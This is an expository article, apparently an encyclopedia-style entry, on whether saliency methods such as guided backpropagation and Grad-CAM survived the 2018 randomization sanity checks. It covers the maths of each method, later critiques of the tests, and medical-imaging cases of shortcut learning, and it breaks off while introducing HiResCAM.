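# Continued citation and deployment of saliency methods after failed sanity checks

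## Saliency maps, faithfulness and what correction would look like

A saliency map is an image overlay that scores each pixel or region of a picture by its supposed importance to a model's output. The models here are neural networks, which learn to classify images by adjusting a very large number of internal weights. Nobody can tell from reading those weights why a network labeled a given chest X-ray "pneumonia". Much of the appeal of saliency maps in medicine is that a patch of red over the lower left lung seems to explain the label.

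However, a saliency map can look right and have little to do with the network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) reported that two popular methods, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, barely respond to what a network has learned, while plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed the same tests. Researchers kept using both guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM afterwards. Whether they ignored the evidence depends on what the maps compute and what people claimed for them.

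### How the maps work

An image classifier takes in an image as a grid of numbers and returns one score for each category it knows. The gradient of a score tells how fast the score would change if each of those input numbers rose by a tiny amount. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, explained the idea with the simplest possible classifier, one that multiplies every pixel by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

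$$S_c(I) = w_c^T I + b_c$$

Here $I$ is the image, $S_c$ the score for category $c$, $w_c$ the list of weights and $b_c$ a constant. The gradient is simply $w_c$, and a pixel with a large weight matters more than a pixel with a small one. A deep network is nothing like this simple overall, but very close to any one image a linear function approximates it, and the gradient at that image supplies the weights. For a colour image, Simonyan and colleagues took the largest absolute value across the colour channels $k$ at each pixel $(i,j)$:

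$$M_{ij} = \max_k \left| \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I_{ijk}} \right|$$

The plain gradient map requires a single run of backpropagation, which works backwards from the score through the layers of the network to the pixels. The map describes only how the score responds to tiny changes in the pixels, so a feature can matter a good deal and still have a gradient near zero where the score has levelled off.

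Guided backpropagation changes one step in that backward run. Most units in an image network compute a weighted sum of their inputs, the pre-activation $z$, and then apply a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs $\max(z, 0)$: positive values go through and negative values become zero. If $R_{\text{out}}$ is the gradient that arrives at the ReLU from above and $R_{\text{in}}$ the gradient it hands down, the ordinary rule is

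$$R_{\text{in}} = \mathbf{1}[z > 0]\; R_{\text{out}}$$

where the bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. The guided rule adds a second condition:

$$R_{\text{in}} = \mathbf{1}[z > 0]\;\mathbf{1}[R_{\text{out}} > 0]\; R_{\text{out}}$$

Suppose a unit has a pre-activation of 3 and an incoming gradient of −2. The unit is on, and raising its output would lower the class score. Ordinary backpropagation passes −2 to the layer below, while guided backpropagation passes 0. The table gives the other combinations, along with the rule of an older technique, the "deconvnet", which depends only on the sign of the gradient.

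| Pre-activation | Incoming gradient | Ordinary backpropagation | Deconvnet | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| −1 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a pixel feeds the unit in the second row with a weight of −1, brightening the pixel lowers the unit's activation. Because the unit counts against the class, the score rises, and the true gradient along that path is (−2) × (−1) = 2. The guided rule sets this path's contribution to zero, so it removes some evidence for the class along with the evidence against it.

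Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) introduced the guided rule in *Striving for Simplicity*, a paper mostly about whether image networks need a component called max-pooling. They wanted clear pictures of what excites units deep inside a network, and the guided rule produced sharper ones than the deconvnet did. They acknowledged in a figure caption that the method does not compute a true gradient "but rather an imputed version". *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), lists the inability to identify negative influence as a clear drawback of both the deconvnet and guided backpropagation.

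Grad-CAM, short for Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping, stops the backward run well before the pixels. A convolutional layer slides small filters of weights across its input and records how strongly each filter responds at each position. The resulting grid of responses, one per filter, is a feature map. Late layers tend to respond to larger and more meaningful things, such as parts of objects, but their grids are small. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, gave each late feature map $A^k$ a weight equal to its average gradient over the $Z$ positions in the grid, added up the weighted maps and discarded negative totals:

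$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i \sum_j \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} \qquad\qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\right)$$

Suppose two feature maps have weights of 0.5 and −0.2. A position where their values are 4 and 1 gets 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.8. A position where their values are 0 and 5 gets −1, which the ReLU changes to 0. The averaging step was later criticized separately.

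In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the grid measured 14 by 14. Stretched over an image 224 pixels wide, each cell covers a block of 16 by 16 pixels, which is why Grad-CAM heatmaps look like soft blobs. Guided backpropagation has the opposite problem. Its maps are finely detailed, but in a photograph of a cat and a dog the map for "cat" and the map for "dog" came out nearly identical. So Selvaraju and colleagues enlarged the Grad-CAM map to the size of the image and multiplied it, pixel by pixel, with the guided backpropagation map $G$:

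$$\text{Guided Grad-CAM} = \mathrm{upsample}(L^c) \odot G$$

Guided Grad-CAM, the product of the two maps, is sharp and differs between categories. When asked which of two objects a map depicted, 43 online workers were right 61% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44% with guided backpropagation alone. But details such as stripes and whiskers still come from guided backpropagation, and the Grad-CAM factor only determines where they appear and how strongly.

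### Faithfulness, plausibility and localization

People judge these maps by three different criteria, often without saying which. Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what the model computed. Plausibility is how reasonable the explanation looks to a person, whether or not it is faithful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) drew this distinction for language models and warned that confusing the two is dangerous, especially when someone acts on the explanation. Localization is how well a map overlaps the object or lesion that experts marked. A common test is whether the map's highest point falls inside the experts' outline.

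A heatmap can be plausible and well localized without being faithful. Suppose one hospital treats most of the pneumonia patients in a training set and prints a text marker in the corner of its X-rays. A network trained on those images may learn to detect the marker. Such a feature, which predicts the label in the training data for the wrong reason, is called a shortcut. Suppose the network then predicts pneumonia for a patient at that hospital who has it in the right lung, and the heatmap covers that lung. A radiologist would find the map reasonable, and it counts as a localization hit because its peak lies inside the lesion. But the map is unfaithful, because erasing the marker would change the prediction and covering the lung would not. A faithful map would highlight the corner, which would look absurd to the radiologist and count as a localization miss.

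The example is only slightly simplified. *ExSum* (2022) describes a COVID-19 dataset in which most positive X-rays came from one hospital that specialized in pneumonia, and had the hospital's name as a watermark. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee found that their networks lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from outside the training source, which suggests that they had learned features of the source as well as the disease. Saliency maps did help in that research. The University of Washington's Allen School (2021) published examples in which the maps emphasized image corners and laterality tokens, the letters that mark left and right, in addition to the lungs or instead of them.

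*Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* used both Grad-CAM and gradient maps on the same network. The Grad-CAM maps consistently highlighted clinically relevant regions, often the lower lungs and the edge of the heart. The finer gradient maps highlighted similar areas, but also monitor wiring, tubes and annotations on the X-rays. Someone who saw only the Grad-CAM maps could easily have missed some of these.

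A saliency map centred on the lungs also does not show, on its own, that the classifier relied on them. *Computer-aided diagnostic for classifying chest X-ray images using deep ensemble learning* examined Grad-CAM heatmaps for pneumonia, found that only a few highlighted areas outside the chest, and concluded that marks outside the lungs were not decisive. That conclusion assumes the maps are faithful, which is in doubt. Even a network that uses the right organ may also use a shortcut. *Mask of Truth* reports a network that detected enlarged hearts using both the heart and pacemakers.

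Localization scores are ambiguous for the same reason. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026), the Grad-CAM peak for DenseNet-121, a standard convolutional network, fell inside the reference outline for 57.5% of 520 findings, compared with 88.8% for radiologists asked to mark the most representative point. The score alone doesn't show whether Grad-CAM misidentifies the image regions the network relies on, or identifies them correctly and the network often relies on regions outside the outline.

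Experts can't determine whether an explanation is faithful just by judging it, either. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that if people already understood the model well enough to do that, they would not need the explanation. Testing faithfulness requires intervening on the image or the network. Selvaraju and colleagues masked patches of an image, recorded how much the class score changed, and compared the result with each map. The rank correlation, which would be 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation. Grad-CAM's agreement was better than that of competing methods but still weak.

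A cleaner way to test saliency maps is to train a network on data with a planted shortcut. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) added the hospital tag "MGH" to the hand X-rays of children before puberty and trained a network to estimate age group. They then added the tag to X-rays the network had placed in other groups, and counted the network as reliant on the tag if it moved more than 85% of them into the pre-puberty group. This test shows whether the network uses the tag without relying on saliency maps, so researchers can check the maps against the result.

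### What would count as correction

From here on, "correction" means a change in practice after a published failure. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) outlines three such changes. People can safely reject a method for any task that depends on something the method is insensitive to. They can run the paper's tests on a method before deploying it. They can also claim less for a method, since a map that depends only on a network's architecture, and not on its learned weights, might still be useful where knowledge of the architecture is enough.

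Dropping a method is the simplest response to a failed sanity check, but also the hardest to attribute to the evidence. A laboratory may abandon guided backpropagation because it read the critique or because its software came with a newer tool. Only a statement from the laboratory citing the critique, or a drop in use soon after the critique appeared, suggests that the critique was the reason.

Researchers who keep using a saliency method can still count as correcting their practice if they test it on their own network and their own kind of image, and report the result. Citing someone else's successful test is weaker evidence. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that faithfulness comes in degrees and may vary with the model, the task and even the individual input, so good results on photographs of animals don't show that a method can be trusted on mammograms. By the same argument, a single counterexample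 does not make a method useless everywhere.

Narrower claims about saliency maps need close reading, because a paper can weaken its claim about localization without weakening its claim about faithfulness. *PulmoX-Net*, which presents a classifier for nine categories of chest X-ray, cautions that Grad-CAM offers coarse localization and does not definitively mark disease. Yet the same passage presents the heatmaps as showing the regions that contributed strongly to the prediction, and the support it offers is a plausibility rating of 4.39 out of 5 from clinicians.

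Continued use does not by itself show that correction failed. Researchers with a new method need old ones to compare it with. *Towards Trainable Saliency Maps in Medical Imaging* (Aggarwal, Arun and colleagues, 2020) used existing saliency maps as baselines for finding pneumonia on X-rays. Other researchers want to locate an object and care little about how the network reached its answer. Simonyan and colleagues entered their gradient maps in the localization part of a 2013 image-recognition contest, where they had a 46.4% error rate against the winner's 29.9%. Selvaraju and colleagues used Grad-CAM to help train a network that outlines objects. Such work is judged by whether the box or outline is right, and an unfaithful map can still produce a correct one.

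Critics of saliency methods also need to use them. Adebayo and colleagues included guided backpropagation in their 2022 experiments, four years after it failed the first tests. When the network relied on the hospital tag, guided backpropagation marked the tag better than the three other gradient-based methods they tried. Its maps had a similarity of 0.81 to the ideal map, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.65 to 0.67 for the others. But it was also the most prone to false alarms. On tagged X-rays, its maps for a network that ignored the tag had a similarity of 0.68 to its maps for the network that relied on it, compared with 0.51 to 0.55 for the other methods.

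A citation count would not distinguish that experiment from a hospital team's use of a guided backpropagation map as proof that its network relies on the lungs. Only the team's use could be evidence that correction is missing, and only if the team neither tested the map nor limited its claims about what the map could prove.

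## The randomization tests, which methods failed, and the dispute over the result

Adebayo and colleagues built two tests of whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. The model randomization test replaces the network's learned weights with random ones and compares the maps before and after. The label randomization test trains a second copy of the network on shuffled labels and compares its maps with those of a copy trained on the true labels. A method whose maps look the same after randomization can't help anyone find out what the network learned.

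### How the tests work

If a classifier with two inputs computes the score $3x_1 - x_2$, its gradient map is (3, −1). Replacing the weights with random values of 0.2 and 0.7 changes the map to (0.2, 0.7), so the gradient method passes the test. An edge detector, which is software that marks sharp changes in brightness, would return the same outlines in both cases because it doesn't use the classifier.

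Adebayo and colleagues mostly used cascading randomization, in which they randomized the network's weights one layer at a time, from the output layer down to the input, leaving each layer random until all of them were. They also randomized single layers while keeping the others intact, to see which layers a saliency map depends on. They drew the new weights from a truncated normal distribution, and a uniform distribution gave the same results.

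"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" mainly tested Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. The network's top five guesses include the right category 93.9% of the time. The researchers randomized its weights in 17 stages. They also tested two small networks, one convolutional and one fully connected, on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and Fashion MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing.

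The label randomization test used only the small networks. Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained each network until it gave the shuffled label for more than 95% of the training images. A network can do this only by memorizing, and it does no better than guessing on new images. They illustrated the test with the example of CT scans given random diagnoses. If an explanation stays the same after the shuffle, it explained nothing about how scans relate to diagnoses.

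Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps by eye and with four measures of similarity. Two were versions of Spearman rank correlation, which orders the pixels of each map by score and checks whether the orders agree. One version kept the signs of the scores and the other used absolute values, so a pixel whose score went from +5 to −5 counted as a complete reversal in the first and as unchanged in the second. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows of the two maps. HOG (histogram of gradients) correlation summarizes the directions of the edges in each block of 16 by 16 pixels and correlates the summaries from the two maps.

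To calibrate the measures, they compared the gradient maps of 50 photographs with random noise. All four averages fell within 0.002 of zero. A score well above zero after randomization therefore means that part of the original map survived.

### Which methods passed

| Method | Map after weight randomization | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Changed | Passed |
| Grad-CAM | Changed | Passed |
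| Guided backpropagation | Stayed the same | Failed |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Stayed the same | Failed |
| Integrated gradients | Kept its outlines, lost its signs | Mixed |
| Gradient times input | Kept its outlines, lost its signs | Mixed |

Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed on every network and dataset, no matter how many layers were random. Adebayo and colleagues also tried guided backpropagation on an Inception v4 network that estimates children's ages from skeletal X-rays. The trained network's map was virtually indistinguishable from the map for a copy with completely random weights.

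The failure was less clear-cut when the labels were shuffled. The guided backpropagation maps changed visibly but still assigned positive scores to most of the digit, so someone who saw only the map from the network that had memorized the shuffled labels could easily have found it reasonable. The plain gradient maps changed substantially, and the Grad-CAM maps also changed and became more disconnected.

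Grad-CAM passed the sanity checks, so the statement that it failed them misreports the paper. It is easy to confuse with Guided Grad-CAM, which did fail. One of the paper's graphs can also mislead readers. On Inception v3, Grad-CAM's SSIM scores are at the top of the graph beside those of the two failed methods, so by this measure its maps hardly changed. Adebayo and colleagues still judged Grad-CAM sensitive to the weights. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) correctly reports that only two of the methods fully passed.

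The mixed results came from methods that multiply a gradient by the image itself. Gradient times input does this directly, pixel by pixel. Integrated gradients starts from a baseline image $\bar{x}$, usually all zeros, moves in small steps to the real image $x$, averages the gradients along the way and multiplies the average by the difference between the two images:

$$E_{\text{IG}}(x) = (x - \bar{x}) \odot \int_0^1 \nabla S\big((1-t)\,\bar{x} + t\,x\big)\, dt$$

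Here $\nabla S$ is the gradient of the class score, and $t$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real image.

In an MNIST image the background pixels are zero, so their scores are zero whatever the gradient is. Only the strokes of the digit can have nonzero scores, so the digit's outline shows up even if the gradient is random. The gradient still determines the sign of each score. On Inception v3, the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, while the other three measures stayed high. A bird in the test photograph remained recognizable in the map after several more stages of randomization.

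Whether that counts as a failure depends on what the user looks at. Mukund Sundararajan and Ankur Taly, two of the creators of integrated gradients, objected in 2018 to an earlier paper by four of the same researchers. Sundararajan and Taly showed that integrated gradients passes cascading randomization if the comparison keeps the signs of the scores, as Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) recount in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. This is a good defense for an analyst who works with the signed scores, but it does little for a doctor whose screen shows only the size of each score, because that picture would look much the same for a random network.

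*Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) confirmed that the multiplier was responsible. The researchers removed $(x - \bar{x})$ from integrated gradients and repeated the cascading test on an Inception network. From the third randomized layer on, the maps looked random, and their SSIM scores were almost half those of the standard version. They then fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to classify the sentiment of sentences, and integrated gradients responded to randomization with or without the multiplier. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, and the analyst adds up the scores over that list, so the multiplier's contributions largely cancel out. Kokhlikyan and colleagues recommended that users compare their maps with and without the multiplier. Guided backpropagation has no such multiplier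 and fails for another reason, so this remedy isn't available for it.

### Why guided backpropagation barely changes

Adebayo and colleagues noticed that guided backpropagation and its variants produced the maps most like the output of an edge detector. They explained part of the resemblance with a very small network that slides one 3 by 3 filter over a grayscale image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. The gradient at a pixel then depends only on which of the nine ReLUs around it are active. In an even area, they are all active or all inactive, so every pixel gets the same gradient. Along an edge, only some are active, so the edge stands out in the map even if the filter is random.

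This applies to plain gradients as well, so it doesn't explain why guided backpropagation did so much worse. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) explained this in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*. They proved that in a random network with one convolutional layer, guided backpropagation approximately reproduces the input image, whichever category the user asks about.

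The proof concerns one patch of the image, $y$, and the many random filters applied to it. Each filter $w$ contributes to the class score through another random weight, $V$. The plain gradient at the patch is the sum of $V w$ over the active filters. Since $V$ is negative as often as it is positive, the contributions cancel out and leave noise. Guided backpropagation discards the negative values of $V$, so the remaining filters all have positive weights and their contributions don't cancel.

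The remaining filters also have something in common. A filter is on only if $w^T y > 0$, which means that it points at least roughly in the direction of the patch. Take a patch of two pixels with values (1, 0). A filter is on if its first weight is positive, while its second weight can have either sign. Averaged over many such filters, the first weight is positive and the second is zero, so the average points in the direction of (1, 0), the patch itself. If the random weights have standard deviation $c$, the general result is

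$$\mathbb{E}\left[w\,\mathbf{1}[w^T y > 0]\right] = \frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{y}{\lVert y \rVert}$$

Putting all the patches back in place gives approximately the original image. The derivation assumes independent, normally distributed weights, many filters, and patches of about equal overall strength. Nie and colleagues calculated that, for color filters of 3 by 3 pixels, at most about 1,000 are needed to keep the error below 0.1. The filters must also be small. A random network with 70,000 hidden units, each connected to the whole image, still could not match the picture quality of a convolutional network with 64 filters.

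A trained network behaves differently because its filters no longer point in all directions. The first layer of an image network typically learns to detect edges, so it filters out patches without edges, and later layers filter out more. Nie and colleagues tested VGG-16, a standard convolutional network, and found that guided backpropagation recovered every fine detail of the image when all the weights were random, but only a partial copy with much of the background missing when the network was trained. The maps therefore depend on some of the learned weights, and Nie and colleagues noted that an ordinary edge detector would not have removed the background.

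Nie and colleagues then kept some trained layers and randomized the rest. When the convolutional layers were trained, the guided backpropagation map looked almost the same whether the final layers, which turn image features into category scores, were trained or random. Randomizing the first convolutional layer made the map blurry. So guided backpropagation can show which patches get through the early filters, but very little of how the network turns them into a decision. In another experiment, they altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that VGG-16 labeled it "busby", a kind of tall fur hat. The plain gradient map changed a lot, but the guided backpropagation map hardly changed.

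### How far the result depends on the task and the network

MNIST digits are an odd choice for this kind of test because the images contain nothing but the digit. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argued that a random network might respond mainly to the digit, as a trained network should. The two networks' maps could then both be correct, and the task would explain their similarity. ImageNet photographs have a milder form of the same problem, since many show a single object in the center.

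They put the argument in the language of causal inference. The aim of the test is to measure how the choice of network, trained or random, affects the map. But the task influences both the trained network and the images used in the test, so it can distort the comparison. The remedy is to average over the different tasks $t$ from which an image $x$ could have come:

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \left(S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\right)\,\Pr(T = t \mid X = x)$$

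Here $S$ is the saliency map, $M_t$ is a network trained on task $t$, and $M'$ is a random network. The 2018 experiments correspond to a sum over only ordinary tasks. If the two networks' maps differ on some other task that could have produced the same image, the choice of network affects the map.

Yona and Greenfeld built such tasks. In the simplest, they deleted the bottom half of some MNIST digits and trained a network to detect the deletion. For a complete digit, this network's guided backpropagation map differed clearly from that of a random network. In another task, they added a rectangle or an empty circle to some digits, then trained one network to name the digit and another to name the added shape. Guided backpropagation and plain gradients both highlighted the object each network needed for its task.

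Their most realistic task joined two small ImageNet photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon. Only one came from the group of categories that set the label. They fine-tuned a ResNet18 network on these pairs until it reached 77% accuracy. Its guided backpropagation maps covered only the photograph that set the label. Maps from a random network covered both photographs, as did maps from a network trained on ImageNet but not on the pairs.

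These experiments refute the broad claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the model. They fit well with Nie and colleagues' finding in VGG-16 that if the convolutional layers are trained to filter out baboons, the baboon disappears from the map. Yona and Greenfeld judged example maps by eye, but it is easy to see whether a map shows one photograph or two.

The argument is less convincing as an explanation of the original failure. The 2018 tests used the same MNIST digits and ImageNet photographs for plain gradients, and those maps did change when the network's weights were randomized. If a random network singled out the digit, a faithful method should have shown it, but the plain gradient of a random network is close to noise. The proof by Nie and colleagues offers a simpler explanation, which is that the digit appears clearly because guided backpropagation copies the image.

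A method's test result depends on the network as well as the task. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) ran the tests on networks that find objects in a photograph and draw boxes around them. They scored the change in each map on six visual criteria, such as whether the texture changed and whether the randomized map still looked like the output of an edge detector. Guided backpropagation scored 7 with EfficientDet-D0, 5 with SSD and 1 with Faster R-CNN. Integrated gradients scored 7, 5 and 5 with the same three detectors.

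The score of 7 arises because EfficientDet-D0 has no ReLU units, so the guided rule never applies and the method reduces to the plain gradient. The score of 1 shows that it can be hard to decide what counts as passing. Randomizing Faster R-CNN produced a checkerboard pattern in the maps, which kept their SSIM scores high. Padmanabhan and colleagues call this a failure in their figure captions, but conclude in the text that every method passed, because the maps had changed. Medical images can also give a different result from photographs. Guided backpropagation passed in a chest X-ray study discussed in the next section.

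### Noise and the order of randomization

Binder and colleagues criticized how the randomization test was scored, beginning with a contradiction between its results and those of another test. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three networks, they blurred the 30 highest-scoring regions in each saliency map, one after another, and measured how far the class score fell. Guided backpropagation was much better than plain gradients, gradient times input or integrated gradients at finding regions that affected the class score. In the randomization test, it ranked well behind all three.

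They traced part of the contradiction to SSIM. One factor in its formula measures whether two patches, $A$ and $B$, have the same pattern:

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

The variances $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ measure how much each patch varies, the covariance $\sigma_{AB}$ measures how much they vary together, and $C_2$ is a small constant. Two patches of unrelated noise have a covariance of about zero. If both variances are 0.05 and $C_2$ is 0.001, the formula gives 0.001/0.101, or about 0.01. Because low similarity is good in this test, pure noise gets a nearly perfect score. Adebayo and colleagues had seen the same near-zero values when they calibrated their measures and took them as a sign that the measures worked.

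Plain gradients in deep networks are noisy, and the noise may account for some of their advantage in the test. The formula also suggests why Grad-CAM did badly on SSIM in 2018 but still passed. Adebayo and colleagues computed SSIM in windows five pixels wide, and a Grad-CAM heatmap is so smooth that it hardly varies within such a window. Both variances and the covariance are therefore close to zero, so the factor is close to $C_2/C_2$, or 1, even if the heatmaps highlight different parts of the image.

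Binder and colleagues also objected to randomizing from the top down, because some trained layers remain at the bottom of the network until the last stage. If those layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no layer above them can, whether trained or random, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank before and after randomization. Strong signals from the trained layers also tend to stay strong as they pass through the random ones. Suppose a random unit receives two groups with the same number of inputs, one group ten times as strong as the other. By their formula, when the strong group's total contribution is positive, the weak group has only about a 3% chance of matching it.

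Some networks also contain skip connections, which copy a signal past a layer and add it back afterwards. When Binder and colleagues randomized a single late layer of ResNet-34, the network's scores for the 1,000 ImageNet categories still correlated significantly with the original scores. Its behavior had changed only partly, so a faithful map should also have changed only partly. A method could do better on the test by adding noise, which would make its maps worse.

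Binder and colleagues accept that changing the weights should change the explanation. They conclude that the test can show whether randomization affects a map, but can't rank the methods that pass. The 2018 finding that guided backpropagation fails still stands, because randomization had no visible effect on its maps even when every weight was random and no trained layer remained to preserve anything. The critique does weaken the apparent superiority of plain gradients, which seemed to respond best partly because they were noisy.

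Guided backpropagation's good results on tests that blur regions of the image are also open to doubt. In most ImageNet photographs the labeled object stands out from its surroundings, and blurring it will lower the class score. A method that traces prominent outlines could therefore do well on these tests without reflecting much of how the network classifies the image. Yona and Greenfeld's objection to the choice of task applies here as well as to the randomization test.

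The measurement has problems too. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) examined scores that depend on altering pixels and observing the change in a network's output. They tested four saliency methods and an edge detector on one small network, replacing pixels with either the dataset's average color or random colors. They found that details such as the replacement color could change the measured faithfulness significantly, that scores could be unreliable for individual images, and that rankings of methods based on them could not be trusted. These results make Binder and colleagues' comparison a weak basis for preferring guided backpropagation to plain gradients, but they don't refute it, because Tomsett and colleagues altered single pixels rather than blurring whole regions and did not test guided backpropagation.

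Binder and four of his co-authors had a stake in the question because they had helped create layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the class score among the units of each layer in turn until it reaches the pixels. LRP also does badly in the randomization test but well when regions are blurred. Their stake doesn't affect the point about SSIM, which anyone can check from the formula.

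### Revised versions of the test

In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to repair the test. Two of the four researchers had worked with Binder on the critique. Their first revision, Smooth MPRT (Model Parameter Randomisation Test), addresses the noise by averaging the maps for 50 slightly different noisy copies of an image before comparing the trained network with the randomized one. It also randomizes the network from the bottom up, starting with the early layers.

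Averaging worsened the scores of plain gradients and hardly changed those of guided backpropagation. Noise had inflated the gradient methods' scores, as Binder and colleagues said, but most of the spread between methods remained. The largest gap in SSIM between any two methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16, and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. If noise had been the main reason why plain gradients outperformed guided backpropagation, averaging should have brought the methods much closer together.

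The other revision, Efficient MPRT, gives up comparing pairs of maps. It measures how disordered a map is, using the entropy $\xi$ of its scores, and calculates the relative increase after full randomization:

$$\hat{q} = \frac{\xi(\hat{e}) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

where $e$ is the map from the trained network and $\hat{e}$ the map from the random one. If the entropy goes from 2.0 to 2.5, the score is 0.25. A map that was noisy to begin with has little room to become more disordered, so noise no longer earns a good score. Hedström and colleagues applied this version to ten saliency methods on four combinations of network and dataset. No method was consistently the best, and none of the maps from random networks became as disordered as a truly random map. They concluded that all ten methods performed poorly in absolute terms.

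Neither revision has replaced the original. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists the model randomization test as a single measure of faithfulness, citing both the 2018 paper and the later work by Binder, Hedström and others. The software library Quantus includes the Hedström revisions and lets users randomize from the top down, from the bottom up or one layer at a time.

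The choice of setting can change the result considerably. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) used all three settings to test a tool that explains why a network treats two images as similar or different. When the randomization reached the fourth layer, the rank correlation with the original map was 0.02 from the top down and −0.18 from the bottom up. When only the fourth layer was randomized, the correlation was 0.92. The paper concluded that the tool depends heavily on the model, which is a fair reading of the two cumulative settings, but the 0.92 alone would probably have led to the opposite conclusion.

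Two other papers use different variants of the randomization test. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) randomizes ten randomly chosen layers, measures the change on 32 pet photographs, and adds a separate check that shuffles the image's pixels. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomizes the last three layers of VGG-16. It cites the objections of Binder and colleagues and treats the test as one diagnostic among others. For SplitLRP, one of the methods it examines, the maps before and after randomization were nearly identical, with a HOG similarity of about 0.99 and a rank correlation of about 1.00.

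Those numbers would be a plain failure under the original reading, but under Binder's they could partly reflect the many trained layers that were still in place. When a paper reports that a method "passed the sanity checks," readers therefore also need to know which layers were randomized, in what order, whether the comparison kept the signs, and how much change counted as enough.

### What a pass or a failure establishes

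*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* ends with the hope that it will lead to more rigorous evaluation, "rather than a verdict on existing methods". A method that fails the randomization tests can still trace the outline of an object, but it must pass them to be useful for debugging a network, finding a shortcut or showing that a classifier relies on the lungs.

The objections to the test don't remove this requirement. The guided backpropagation map of the child's X-ray may be right to highlight the bones, if they are what a good network should use, as Yona and Greenfeld's argument would allow. But a network with random weights produced practically the same map, so a radiologist can't tell from it whether the trained network uses the bones, or whether that network has learned anything at all. To find out, the radiologist would need a task on which the two networks produce different maps, and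 a test that shows they do.

A single failed test is also limited evidence against a method. If only a few layers were randomized and the network's output hardly changed, an unchanged map may be faithful. If the images contain only the object, researchers should repeat the test on images with several objects. They can check for both problems before they reject the method.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), which offers a checklist for reporting this kind of explanation, points out that a method can pass both randomization tests and still be uninformative. In an extreme case, a program could feed a network's weights into a random number generator and color the image with the result. Changing any weight, or training on different labels, would change the map completely. The program would pass both tests with almost perfect scores, but its maps would contain no usable information about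 which pixels matter.

Grad-CAM is far better than that program, but its passing the randomization tests in 2018 is the same kind of evidence. It shows that the heatmap depends on the learned weights, but doesn't establish that the network used the regions in red.

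## The separate evidence on Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM passed the randomization tests in 2018, so the case against it rests on other evidence. In 2020, two researchers at Duke University found a flaw in how it combines gradients. Radiology researchers compared its heatmaps with the areas doctors had marked as diseased, and others removed the highlighted regions to see whether the network's prediction changed. The results don't all agree, partly because a heatmap can miss the disease and still correctly show what the network used.

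### The averaging flaw

Grad-CAM gives each feature map a single weight, the average of its gradients over all positions. Draelos and Carin (2020) showed in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* that this averaging can make Grad-CAM highlight places that did not raise the class score.

Suppose a network has one late feature map, a grid of two by two cells, with these activations $A$ and gradients $G$:

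$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 4 \end{pmatrix} \qquad\qquad G = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & -0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The filter has an activation of 4 at both the top left and the bottom right, but the top-left activation raises the class score and the bottom-right one lowers it. The average gradient is (1 + 0 + 0 − 0.5)/4 = 0.125. Grad-CAM multiplies the whole feature map by this average, so both active cells get a score of 0.5 and the same shade of red. If we multiply each activation by its own gradient instead, the top left gets 4 and the bottom right gets −2.

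Draelos and Carin proposed this position-by-position product as a replacement for Grad-CAM and named it HiResCAM, for High-Resolution Class Activation Mapping:

$$L^c_{\text{HiRes}} = \sum_k \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k} \odot A^k$$

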